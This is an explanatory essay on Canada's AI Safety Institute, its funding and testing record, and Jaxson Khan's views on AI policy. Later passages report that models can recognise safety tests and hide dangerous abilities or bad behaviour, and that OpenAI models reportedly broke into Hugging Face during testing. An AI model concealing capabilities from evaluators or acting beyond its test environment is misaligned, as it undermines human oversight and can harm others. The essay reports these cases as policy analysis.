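# Jaxson Khan on the Canadian AI Safety Institute and government AI safety institutes

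## Khan's role in the 2024 federal budget for AI

Jaxson Khan is a Canadian technology consultant who advised the country's innovation minister on artificial intelligence while the federal government was preparing its 2024 budget. That budget put $2.4 billion into AI (amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise). Most of the money was for computing power, and $50 million was for a new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024.

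An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks to the public. Governments began founding them in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, when models were improving fast and officials mostly had to rely on developers' own accounts of what the models could do. Britain and the United States announced plans for theirs that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, England. According to *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024), by the following April the British government had agreements with eight leading developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, for access to their models. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister Khan worked for, said at the same summit that his office was looking into an institute for Canada and more domestic computing capacity, both of which were later included in the budget.

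Khan came to government from start-ups. He had been Director of Growth at Fable, an accessibility technology company, and co-created AskAI, one of Canada's first podcasts about AI, according to the Munk School's biography *Jaxson Khan* (2026). In an August 2025 interview, Poets & Thinkers' *AI Sovereignty & the Literacy Gap*, he recalled a friend telling him that a minister wanted a "tech person" to take on some policy files. He became a senior policy adviser covering AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, competition and intellectual property. He has also been chief of staff at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. He now runs a consultancy, Aperture AI, and is a senior fellow at the Munk School, the University of Toronto's school for public policy and world affairs, where he teaches a master's course on AI policy and digital transformation.

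Khan's published biographies give no dates for his government job. The best evidence is Lobbied Canada's *Jaxson Khan*, a third-party copy of the federal lobbying register. Its recent entries run from 16 February to 16 May 2024, and in the last of them Aidan Gomez contacted Khan on behalf of Cohere, Canada's largest developer of AI models. Khan probably started well before February, because the page counts eleven contacts each from Microsoft Canada and the Council of Canadian Innovators, and nine each from Google Canada and BlackBerry, far more than the thirteen dates it lists. He was in the job when the government announced its AI funding.

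### The package of April 2024

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced the package in Montreal on 7 April 2024, nine days before his finance minister tabled the budget. The package's six funding lines total $2,405.1 million.

| Line | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers, start-ups and growing companies | $2 billion | 83.2% |
| Regional Development Agencies, for AI start-ups and for adoption in sectors such as agriculture and health care | $200 million | 8.3% |
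| AI Assist, a National Research Council program for small and medium-sized businesses | $100 million | 4.2% |
| Skills training for workers in sectors that AI may disrupt | $50 million | 2.1% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | 2.1% |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner, to enforce the proposed AI law | $5.1 million | 0.2% |

The government promised 40 times as much money for compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models) as for the institute. The think tank The Dais noted in its reaction to the budget that the spending would be spread over five years. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024* also lists $3.5 million over two years for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative.

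The compute line had two parts. A new AI Compute Access Fund would help researchers and companies pay for processing power in the near term. A "sovereign compute strategy", which the government had not yet written, would then encourage the building of Canadian-owned AI infrastructure in Canada.

Canada had a real shortage of computing capacity. Hemmadi cites a March 2024 count by The Dais that put Canada's academic and public-sector capacity at 41 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Britain had 82 and the United States almost 3,726. The United States has roughly eight times Canada's population, so its public capacity per person was still about eleven times Canada's. In 2022, Canada's public compute provider, the Digital Research Alliance, received applications for almost five times as much AI chip time as it could supply.

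The announcement described the institute much more briefly. The institute was to work with international partners and help Canada understand and protect itself against the risks of "advanced or nefarious" AI systems, including risks to specific communities. The breakdown of the $50 million came out later.

The smallest item, $5.1 million for the commissioner's office that would enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, depended on Parliament passing the act. The government had introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have regulated AI in the private sector, focusing on the systems that matter most for health, safety and human rights. A House of Commons committee was due to start going through the bill clause by clause the day after Trudeau's announcement, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 (Lowey, 2026, *Fully sovereign AI is not possible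 for Canada*). This left the commissioner with no act to enforce. The institute needed no such act and was already running by then.

Khan had worked on the privacy half of that bill. He says it failed because the government tried to do privacy and AI at once, in a three-part bill that was "maybe too big, too unwieldy" for members of Parliament to get through in reasonable time. He would have preferred one big thing at a time. By mid-2026 the government of Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor, had tabled a separate bill on private-sector privacy, C-36. Khan doesn't seem to think the lack of an AI law is Canada's most urgent gap, though. In a February 2026 interview for BetaKit's *An insider's take on Canada's AI task force report*, he said that if Canada fails to shore up its industries, its choice of regulations won't matter much, "because we won't have control".

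### Khan's case for public compute

Khan seems to have published nothing under his own name about the budget or the institute in 2024, so his explanation of the package dates from after he left government. His fullest account, in the Poets & Thinkers interview, is almost entirely about compute.

Khan says Canada has some of the world's best AI researchers but has long been short of capital, and both money and people drift to Silicon Valley. AI made this problem worse because training and running models requires so much infrastructure. Start-ups, especially the larger ones, kept telling the government that compute was a high cost. The plan Khan describes has the same two parts as the budget line. In the short term, the government would subsidise access to available compute. Over the medium and long term, it would help get infrastructure built that Canadian companies could rely on, ideally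 under Canadian control and perhaps at below-market rates for start-ups and researchers. He says the people working on the plan saw it as "potentially a home run".

Khan also points to spending in other countries. The United States was spending billions on computing for researchers, France was backing its own developer, Mistral, and Japan and Denmark were investing too. American AI companies also had what he calls corporate subsidies, with Microsoft funding OpenAI, and Google and Amazon funding Anthropic.

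Khan wants a base amount of sovereign compute for sensitive government work, start-ups and researchers. He says the aim was never to replace Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because the government will never have the capital and the costs would outweigh the benefits anyway. I think keeping the goal fairly modest makes his case more defensible, since $2 billion could plausibly shorten the queue of researchers waiting for compute but not pay for a Canadian rival to the big American clouds.

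Hemmadi's reporting from April 2024 supports Khan's account of the demand. Executives had been calling on the government to address the price and supply of processing power, and warning that Canada would otherwise fall behind. Gomez of Cohere contacted Khan twice in May 2024, though the lobbying listing doesn't include a subject for either contact. Elsewhere in the interview, Khan briefly praises government safety institutes in general, but he never says why Canada's got $50 million or who in government argued for it.

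His biographies leave the same question open, because they describe the $2.4 billion in two different ways. The podcast's guest page, Poets & Thinkers' *Jaxson Khan*, credits him with a "pivotal role" in a $2.4 billion investment in "AI compute, adoption, and safety". The Munk School's biography and ITIF's *Jaxson Khan*, on the website of an American technology think tank, both credit him with a pivotal role in designing "the $2.4 billion AI Sovereign Compute Strategy". Lowey likewise calls Khan and Sean Mullin, a colleague at the Munk School, "key architects" of a $2.4 billion compute strategy.

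The podcast's version fits the budget better, because the whole package was $2.4 billion and the compute strategy accounted for $2 billion of it. The difference affects whether Khan can be considered a founder of the safety institute. He worked for the minister responsible, and the show notes to Law Bytes' *Jaxson Khan With an Insider Perspective on AI Policy Development in Canada* (2026) describe AI as one of his lead responsibilities. He probably had some involvement with the institute, since it was in the package he helped develop, but the specific credit he gets is for compute.

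### Catching up

Two weeks after the budget's release, the columnist David Crane argued that the $2.4 billion was long overdue and that Canada needed it just to stay competitive, so it should not be mistaken for leadership. Crane (2024), in *Budget’s AI investment is Canada playing catch-up*, also asked where the strategy was and what defined outcomes would show whether the spending worked.

Khan acknowledged in 2025 that Canada was "probably behind the curve" on compute, but he hoped the program would close the gap quickly and perhaps eventually put the country ahead.

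The government had a partial answer on strategy. Canada adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, before any other country, and had committed $568.8 million to it across two rounds. But that money mostly helped universities recruit and keep leading researchers, which Canada was already good at. For compute, the government promised a strategy and a consultation in its April announcement, so it had decided how much to spend before it had a plan. When the Carney government published a broader strategy in 2026, AI for All, with targets for growth, jobs and business adoption, Khan welcomed it in Policy Options as "the strategy Canada has been missing". He wasn't answering Crane, but that line is hard to read as a defence of the 2024 budget. In the same article he complains about Canada's habit of spreading innovation money broadly and thinly. The $200 million for the regional agencies, which he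 doesn't mention, looks to me like a fair example.

### The compute money by late 2026

On 5 December 2024, eight months after the $2 billion was announced, Champagne launched the plan for spending it, the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). The strategy set aside up to $700 million for new or expanded data centres, through a competition called the AI Compute Challenge (Jenna Sudds MP, *Launch of the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*). Another $300 million was for the Access Fund, leaving about $1 billion for the rest of the strategy.

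In November 2026 the government added $700 million to the Access Fund, bringing it to $1 billion, and opened a call for health and life science companies with a deadline of 4 January 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. The fund will now pay up to 80% of eligible costs when a company buys its compute from a Canadian-owned and -controlled provider, according to McIntyre's *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (2026).

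That rule addresses a problem with the original idea. A subsidy that companies could spend anywhere would tend to go to the firms Canada wanted to depend on less, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold an estimated 85% of the country's public cloud market, a figure Khan cites from the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a think tank. But the new rule also gives start-ups a reason to choose a provider for its ownership when another might suit them better.

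The long-term half of the plan has moved more slowly. In mid-2026, more than two years after Trudeau's announcement, Khan still described the public AI supercomputer as "promised". He thought it could help start-ups and researchers if it offered leading Nvidia chips at below-market rates, as he says Britain has done with its Isambard-AI cluster. The federal budget of November 2026 proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026).

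## How the Canadian AI Safety Institute is organised and funded

Champagne launched the Canadian institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024, seven months after the budget announcement. The institute's initial budget is $50 million over five years, an average of $10 million a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It is an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department Champagne ran. It oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign counterparts, but other organisations do most of the research.

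More than half the money, $27 million, goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that already ran the national AI strategy for the government. CIFAR funds independent scientists, who apply with their own ideas. It also helps Canada's three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto) hire staff scientists to work on safety, according to Hemmadi's launch-day report, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024).

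The second stream belongs to the National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, which runs projects that the government chooses. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, gives cybersecurity and national security as examples of the government's priorities. The $23 million left after CIFAR's share, an average of $4.6 million a year, has to cover the council's projects, the department's office and the institute's other work. Neither the launch release nor the department's later briefing notes divide that sum further, so the budget for testing models could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars a year to a few million.

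Officials chose this design to "leverage existing resources and partnerships", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister. That was sensible with $10 million a year, because Canada already had the researchers and could start quickly without building a laboratory. But much of the expertise the institute pays for stays in universities and research institutes, where a minister can't simply call on it.

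### The two kinds of risk in its mandate

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute names two kinds of risk on its website. One comes from synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio or video) and includes impersonation and fraud, such as a criminal cloning someone's voice to ask a relative for money. The other comes from developing or deploying systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". That wording is broad enough to cover both a model that helps people break into computer networks and a system that its operators can no longer correct or switch off.

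In February 2026 Mark Schaan, the department's associate deputy minister, gave a slightly more specific list to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology. He said the institute was working on deepfakes, cyber capabilities, malicious uses and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) (*Evidence*, 2026). But some of the research it funds doesn't fit easily under either heading. One of its larger projects deals with AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly, which is a real problem but has little to do with fraud or loss of control.

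The institute's role is to fund research and inform policy, according to Lowey (2025) in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. It has no regulatory authority, so it can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

### What the research money has bought

CIFAR's program awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, its first year, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). This figure is easy to confuse with the $2.4 billion AI package. More than 55 experts took part in the program.

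The program makes two main kinds of award. Catalyst Grants are typically $100,000 for up to a year and support risky but promising ideas. Solution Networks are groups that get up to $700,000 over two or three years to work on a longer-term problem. CIFAR announced ten Catalyst projects in June 2025 and two networks that November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Ten grants of the usual size and two networks at the maximum come to exactly $2.4 million, so CIFAR probably divided the money that way.

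One of the two networks studies the effects of fake AI-generated evidence in Canadian courts, and the other studies dialect bias. The Catalyst projects cover misinformation, models that follow human values, and safety in real-world use. Davidson also describes CIPHER, a human-in-the-loop AI system that should help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation campaigns. Mila's AI Safety Studio is working on safeguards for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots, and the Vector Institute has assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

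CIFAR's share would allow $5.4 million a year if spread evenly over five years, and the first year's awards were less than half of that. This isn't necessarily a problem, since the program only opened its first call for proposals in early 2025 and the awards don't seem to include everything it spends on staff scientists. CIFAR announced over $1 million more in awards in March 2026. Still, a $100,000 grant pays for perhaps one or two researchers for a year, with little left for computing time.

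Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist who directs the program with the legal scholar Catherine Régis, said in a February 2025 webinar that Lowey covered that the government's $2 billion for compute "is really just keeping us afloat". He meant that academics would have just enough to make safety research possible. He hopes this research can also make outside audits cheaper. For instance, with the right cryptographic methods, a developer could bear the cost of showing that its system has a required property, instead of the regulator and the public. Régis called the gap between private spending on AI and public spending on safety research "certainly a challenge" with no easy solution.

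Less is public about the National Research Council's side. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 government-directed projects on topics such as deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for evaluating models. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) write in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* that some of the council's work may never be made public, because cybersecurity research will likely include classified projects.

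### Does it test frontier models?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute does some testing, mostly alongside other countries' institutes, but there is little public evidence that it gets early access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). On launch day, a senior official told Hemmadi that the mandate included testing models. The government hadn't yet decided which risks to check for, or whether to seek pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. By then, the American institute had an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Britain's was struggling to get the access developers had promised.

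The department's 2025 note names only one agreement with a developer, a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. Cohere is a domestic partner, but its models are not the ones that worry people most. In February 2025, the institute and its foreign counterparts published joint model-testing results and an inventory of risk assessment tools. The institute has since contributed to tests of how models behave in different languages, covering Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. In July 2025, it published a research agenda on synthetic content for the international network of institutes. Its first blog post, published on 8 July 2026, is a guide to what evaluators should report about their tests.

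In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It then emerged that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June over worrying conversations but had not told the police. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, AI minister Evan Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). By 10 April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, Solomon said, as reported in Karadeglija's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

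He didn't explain what "protocols" covered, but in context he probably meant the company's procedures for spotting dangerous users and deciding when to call the police. Reviewing those procedures is useful, and more than most governments had done at the time of a comparable case, but it differs from testing what a model can do. The institute got this unusual access because a minister was threatening the company with "the hammer" after a massacre.

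The other episode involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Solomon said he was confident that Canada could cope, citing the capabilities of the institute and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Osman and Hemmadi (2026) pointed out in *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* that no Canadian department was on the list for access at that point. The British institute had already tested the model and found that it could attack weakly protected systems on its own in a simulation, but couldn't determine whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

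Canada got access to Mythos in June through the cyber centre, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The centre is a branch of an intelligence agency, whereas in Britain the safety institute did this work. Because the centre defends government networks, it is a reasonable place to send a hacking model, and it may well share what it learns.

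### Which risks should come first?

The institute's supporters have disagreed from the start about what it should study. Duncan Cass-Beggs runs the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Two weeks after the finance minister tabled the budget, Cass-Beggs (2024) welcomed the institute's funding in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* and asked for a highly focused agenda, scientific independence, privileged access to Canadian compute and enough flexibility to hire the right people. He also wanted a second body at the centre of government to turn the institute's findings into policy, since research alone wouldn't make anyone act.

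A month after the launch, Khan and his colleague Matthew da Mota argued that the institute should put the most severe global risks first, such as loss of control of advanced AI or its catastrophic misuse. They say countries can only deal with these risks together, and that an institute with foreign counterparts is well placed to help. They think this focus would protect Canadians and give Canada a place at the centre of the most important international discussions.

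Da Mota and Cass-Beggs also want part of the research budget to go to governance. Someone has to decide when to permit systems with dangerous abilities, how much public risk is acceptable in return for the benefits, and what governments should do together in an emergency. Computer scientists can't settle those questions alone, and Canada has plenty of lawyers and social scientists who could work on them.

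Papernot and Régis described different priorities in February 2025, saying that CIFAR's program would start with known and emerging harms, including deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and discrimination, and leave the longer-term threat to humanity's survival for later. Lowey doesn't report a reason for that order, but both directors linked safety work in general to AI adoption. Régis said people won't use AI if they don't think it is safe, and that unanticipated safety problems would set adoption back. Papernot also pointed to evidence that existing privacy tools can't protect health data from general-purpose AI, a pressing matter in a country with public health care. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, had said at the launch that bias and disinformation needed urgent work, but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

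Cohere also wanted a practical focus. Melika Carroll, its head of global government affairs, told Hemmadi that testing costs start-ups time and money, so they are more likely to take part if it covers what their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. That is probably true, but a company selling to businesses would be expected to want this focus, and its preference is a weak guide to which risks a government should study.

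The two sides disagree less than it sounds. The directors were describing where they would begin, and they speak for CIFAR's $27 million, not for the government's own projects. They chose their first topics using the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which covers both severe and everyday risks. In July 2025, the institute also put $1 million into a partnership with its British counterpart to fund alignment research, the kind of work Cass-Beggs wants.

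Even so, the directors' priorities dominate the first year's projects, and none of those that CIFAR or the department singles out is about who should permit dangerous systems. Wanting people to adopt AI wouldn't by itself justify that balance. The government reports in its 2026 strategy that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. If the aim is to earn their trust, research on deepfakes and bias will leave much of their worry unaddressed. On the other hand, Tumbler Ridge showed that a chatbot already on the market can be involved in something terrible, and an institute that had worked only on future systems would have had little to offer the minister that spring.

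### The institute in late 2026

The Carney government published its AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises $50 million to "expand the capabilities" of the institute so that it can track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out transparent evaluations of AI models. The wording suggests this is new money, which would bring the total since 2024 to $100 million. The strategy gives no time frame for the funding and no staffing target, and the institute's website gives no staff figure. If the new money also lasts five years, the budget would average about $20 million a year while the two commitments overlap.

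Swensrude (2026) reported in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* that the strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending. The institute's share is therefore 2.2%, almost the same as in the 2024 package. A new program to help artists and other creators use AI also gets $50 million.

Evaluation is now an explicit task for the institute, but developers still have no duty to cooperate. Experts in *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens* (McLauchlan, 2026) say the strategy doesn't propose new regulatory measures for how companies use AI. The strategy does promise work with frontier companies against cyber and national security threats, and a certification program for trustworthy products, but it doesn't state a role for the institute in either.

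In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. At a conference in Montreal, Solomon wouldn't say directly whether he thought AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, citing the institute and its $50 million as evidence that Canada had already acted, according to paNOW's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

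The same day, he announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. That total, which includes Germany's share, is up to six times what the strategy gives the institute. The money can't substitute for testing, because LawZero develops AI while the institute studies AI that others have built.

A few days later, Solomon said he was talking to other G7 countries about an international board that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Nearly two years earlier, government officials were still deciding whether the Canadian institute should do such evaluations.

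## What Khan thinks safety institutes should do

Khan's main public statement on AI safety institutes is a single sentence in the August 2025 Poets & Thinkers interview. He says that having government-funded institutes "is probably helpful", that the most powerful models should be tested before deployment, and that "a lot of the top companies" have been willing to take part and have even been quite useful. He also thinks policymakers' jump towards safety after ChatGPT was only partly justified.

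Khan doesn't single out Canada's institute in that interview. A year later, in Policy Options, he wrote that it would gain "far more" from working with allies than from working alone. This advice is about how to organise the testing and doesn't specify which dangers to test for.

Khan also doesn't say what should happen when a model fails a test. He wants testing to make models "as safe as possible", but a test only produces information, and someone must then fix the model or hold it back. In Canada that decision would mostly fall to the developer, because the institute has no regulatory authority and Parliament never passed the AI law.

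### Why he prefers testing to strict rules

Khan made the statement when the host asked why so little had been done to educate the public about AI. He had just answered a broader question about which of today's decisions people will regret in 10, 25 or 50 years. In that answer, he said policymakers should take seriously "even the remote possibility" of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), along with uses nobody can predict that might cause mass harm. But he also thinks much of AI is normal technology, and that most uses people will encounter won't necessarily hurt anyone.

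Testing frontier models before release fits both beliefs, though Khan doesn't spell out the connection. It lets governments focus on the few systems where a catastrophic ability would probably appear first, and leave alone businesses that use chatbots for tasks like drafting a newsletter. But it is weak against harm from ordinary products. A test for hacking or bioweapons skills, for example, wouldn't have flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations.

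Khan would rather see policymakers regulate gradually, and he doesn't expect people to regret holding back from "immediately severe regulations". He favours testing when a model's capabilities are still unknown, but he supports laws against harms that are already visible. He called it a "travesty" that Canada's private-sector privacy law was more than 22 years old, and he wants real penalties for serious breaches. He also wants privacy law to focus on consent where it matters most, such as when an AI system uses someone's financial data to decide on a loan. He supports action against non-consensual deepfakes and the copying of creators' voices.

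The government has since tabled a privacy bill separate from any AI law, as Khan had advised. But Geist (2026), in *Archive for June 15th, 2026*, objects that the bill moves responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to an overloaded commission.

Khan predicted in 2025 that serious AI regulation was a long way off because the United States and China had both pulled back, and that any eventual rules would be lighter and aimed at particular sectors. He has been right about Canada, which still has no comprehensive AI law, as Osler's *Finding the balance* notes. He has been less accurate about the United States, which has intervened much more strongly than he expected. In June 2026 it halted the release of an Anthropic model, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

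### Education alongside testing

Khan expects people to regret the lack of large early investments in AI literacy. A report he worked on, published the week before the interview, found that fewer than 25% of Canadians had any formal or informal training in AI. He argues that industry rushed to build data centres and policymakers rushed to address safety, while public education fell behind. He also wants more inclusive data sets, and training for underserved communities and for people in the middle of the population.

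Khan gives two reasons for putting education first. Many people distrust AI, and he thinks they will be slow to adopt it unless someone helps them understand it. People who know how AI works may also be better at checking what they see, which should help against deepfakes and misinformation.

In spring 2026, on the Royal Bank of Canada podcast *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, Khan said that Canada was one of the only countries without a national education and training framework for AI, which he called "a big gap". Later that year, on Signal49 Research's *Building Canada's AI Advantage*, a podcast about skills, he called for quick retraining of workers who lose their jobs and a national data platform to predict where job losses will occur, but didn't mention testing or safety institutes.

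Khan's argument implies that governments should fund education alongside testing. He doesn't say how much to spend on either, and he doesn't suggest taking money from the institutes. The 2024 package he helped develop included no more money for the Canadian institute than for worker skills training, and far less than for compute. So his complaint about a jump to safety describes policymakers' discussions better than Canada's spending.

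By 2026 the discussion had changed too. Taylor Owen sat on the federal task force that advised on the new AI strategy. In *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), he wrote that only four of its thirty members, including him, focused on safety, and that the rest were there to talk about growth.

The government has started to address the gap in education. Its National AI Literacy Initiative includes a free three-hour course that universities and colleges could begin offering on 21 September 2026, according to HRD's *Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*. The organisers expect to reach up to a million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. Three hours might be enough to learn how to check a suspicious video, but the course is a small start on the mass education Khan describes.

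It's less clear that education will produce the trust Khan hopes for. He says most AI won't be harmful and that education can "help make the case for it", but someone can understand AI well and still want rules, which education can't provide. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta who appeared on the same skills podcast, cited a 2025 survey in which only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI and 75% expected the government to regulate it.

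### Khan on Claude Mythos Preview

Khan recorded the RBC podcast with Yoshua Bengio soon after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, mostly large American technology companies. He thought the restriction was "probably a prudent product safety decision". But he worried about how long it would last, because the model's abilities could leak, or another company could catch up and make a different choice.

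He then asked whether governments are monitoring the threats that could emerge, whether they are building state capacity (their own staff, knowledge and tools) to understand and prepare for those threats, and whether they have made sure that infrastructure is resilient. He was talking about governments in general and didn't mention safety institutes.

These questions go beyond what he said in 2025. Pre-deployment testing is meant to catch a dangerous model before it is released, but in his 2026 questions Khan assumes that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. Canada's financial authorities seem to have been thinking along similar lines. RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that a public-private group led by the Bank of Canada met in April 2026 to discuss Mythos, and predicts that energy, telecoms, transport and water companies will face the same issue next. A safety institute is less well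 placed to protect banks and power grids than the central bank and the cyber centre, so it would probably help most by telling them early what a new model can do.

Khan's most concrete ideas about state capacity come from the 2025 interview. He recalls that when he worked in government, getting data out of the department was so difficult that he sometimes had to go around the chain of command. He wants mid-level officials to have more freedom to act and technologists to spend two or three years in public service on what he calls "tours of duty". His model is a British plan to pay top digital talent around £200,000, which he converts to almost C$400,000. A dozen people on that salary would use up the C$4.6 million a year left in the Canadian institute's original budget after CIFAR's share.

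He also argues that if AI engineers are using AI to speed up work on the next models, governments and charities have to use it too. This seems especially true of testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the pace of development and the soaring cost of compute were putting pressure on the people who evaluate frontier models. AI tools could help them work faster, but running those tools takes more compute.

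### Testing depends on the companies' consent

Khan cites the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as an example of companies cooperating. Canada and ten other jurisdictions agreed there to work together on testing new models from eight leading firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as The Logic reported at the time. But access to the models proved difficult to get, and the British institute was still struggling with it a year later.

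Britain's position had improved by 2026, when its institute tested Mythos while Canada was still waiting. Aaron Rodericks, who leads trust and safety at the social network Bluesky, doubted on the skills podcast that Canada's government and big banks were getting early access to such models to test their own defences. The cyber centre did get Mythos that June. Khan is right that companies have been willing to cooperate, though more with some governments than with others.

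Rodericks gives a reason for Canada to be cautious about making testing compulsory. When Canada passed a law to make Meta pay for news, Meta stopped carrying news in the country. An AI developer could respond to a testing law by releasing its model everywhere except Canada. This is a decent argument for Khan's voluntary approach, at least for a country acting alone. But under that approach, the company decides which models an institute can test, how early it gets access and how long it has to test them.

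Nicolas Papernot, who co-directs CIFAR's safety research program, proposes that universities act as a "transparency bridge" by checking new models for cybersecurity threats before their public release (Pinto, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). This would add expert testers who don't work for a developer or a government, though they would still need the developer's permission.

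Developers also have a legitimate reason to be careful about who gets access to their models. Axios reported that OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. In his 2025 statement, Khan treated testing as a way to make releases safer. The Hugging Face breach showed that testing can be dangerous too, so any institute that wants early access needs a secure place to run the model. Khan hasn't said who should pay for that.

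### Models that recognise a test

Even with full access, testers need good tests. Governments have no standard way to evaluate AI safety, according to CIFAR's *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (2025), and two researchers at the Vector Institute are working on their own methods.

Bengio described a deeper problem on the RBC podcast, that models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, covers several studies in which this happened. Some models hid abilities that people might consider dangerous, such as designing bioweapons, and others hid bad behaviour they would otherwise have shown. Bengio concluded that our ability to track the risks "is getting worse".

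This mainly makes clean test results less reliable. If a model shows a tester how to make a weapon, the tester has learned that it has that ability, whether or not the model knew it was being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that tests detect it nine times out of ten and never flag a safe model. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and successfully hide the ability, that chance rises to about 6%, but the tester sees the same clean result.

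Khan spoke right after Bengio explained this, but he moved on to Mythos without addressing it. His three questions offer a partial answer. If a dangerous model passes its tests, monitoring might catch the harm early, and resilient infrastructure would limit the damage. This works best against hacking, because a bank can fix its software before an attack, and would help much less against a new pathogen. State capacity could improve the tests if governments hired people who can design tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary use, but Khan doesn't say what the new staff should do.

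Bengio is working on a technical answer at LawZero. He wants to build a reliably honest AI and use it as a guardrail that would check each action another AI system is about to take and block the harmful ones. The guardrail would operate while the system was in use, so it wouldn't rely on the system having behaved well in an earlier test. Bengio is optimistic about the method, but LawZero is still developing it.

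On the podcast, Khan welcomed LawZero's work, mostly because it gives countries more options and has commercial promise. He said a model that makes things up 5% of the time isn't acceptable for sensitive work in health or finance, so Canada could gain an advantage by building more reliable ones. Building better models doesn't help an institute that has to judge someone else's model now. The institute should probably treat a clean test result as provisional and keep testing after release, which Khan hasn't called for.

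## Canada in the international network and Khan's case for middle powers

The Canadian institute has done most of its known model testing with foreign counterparts, through an international network. The network began with a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. It first met in San Francisco that November, just over a week after Champagne launched Canada's institute. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not on the list.

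In San Francisco, members and private funders announced more than US$11 million for research on synthetic content. Canada later published the network's research agenda on that subject. The American, British and Singaporean institutes also presented a trial joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, covering its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several languages. Because Meta had released the model four months earlier, the test served more to practise shared methods than to check the model's safety.

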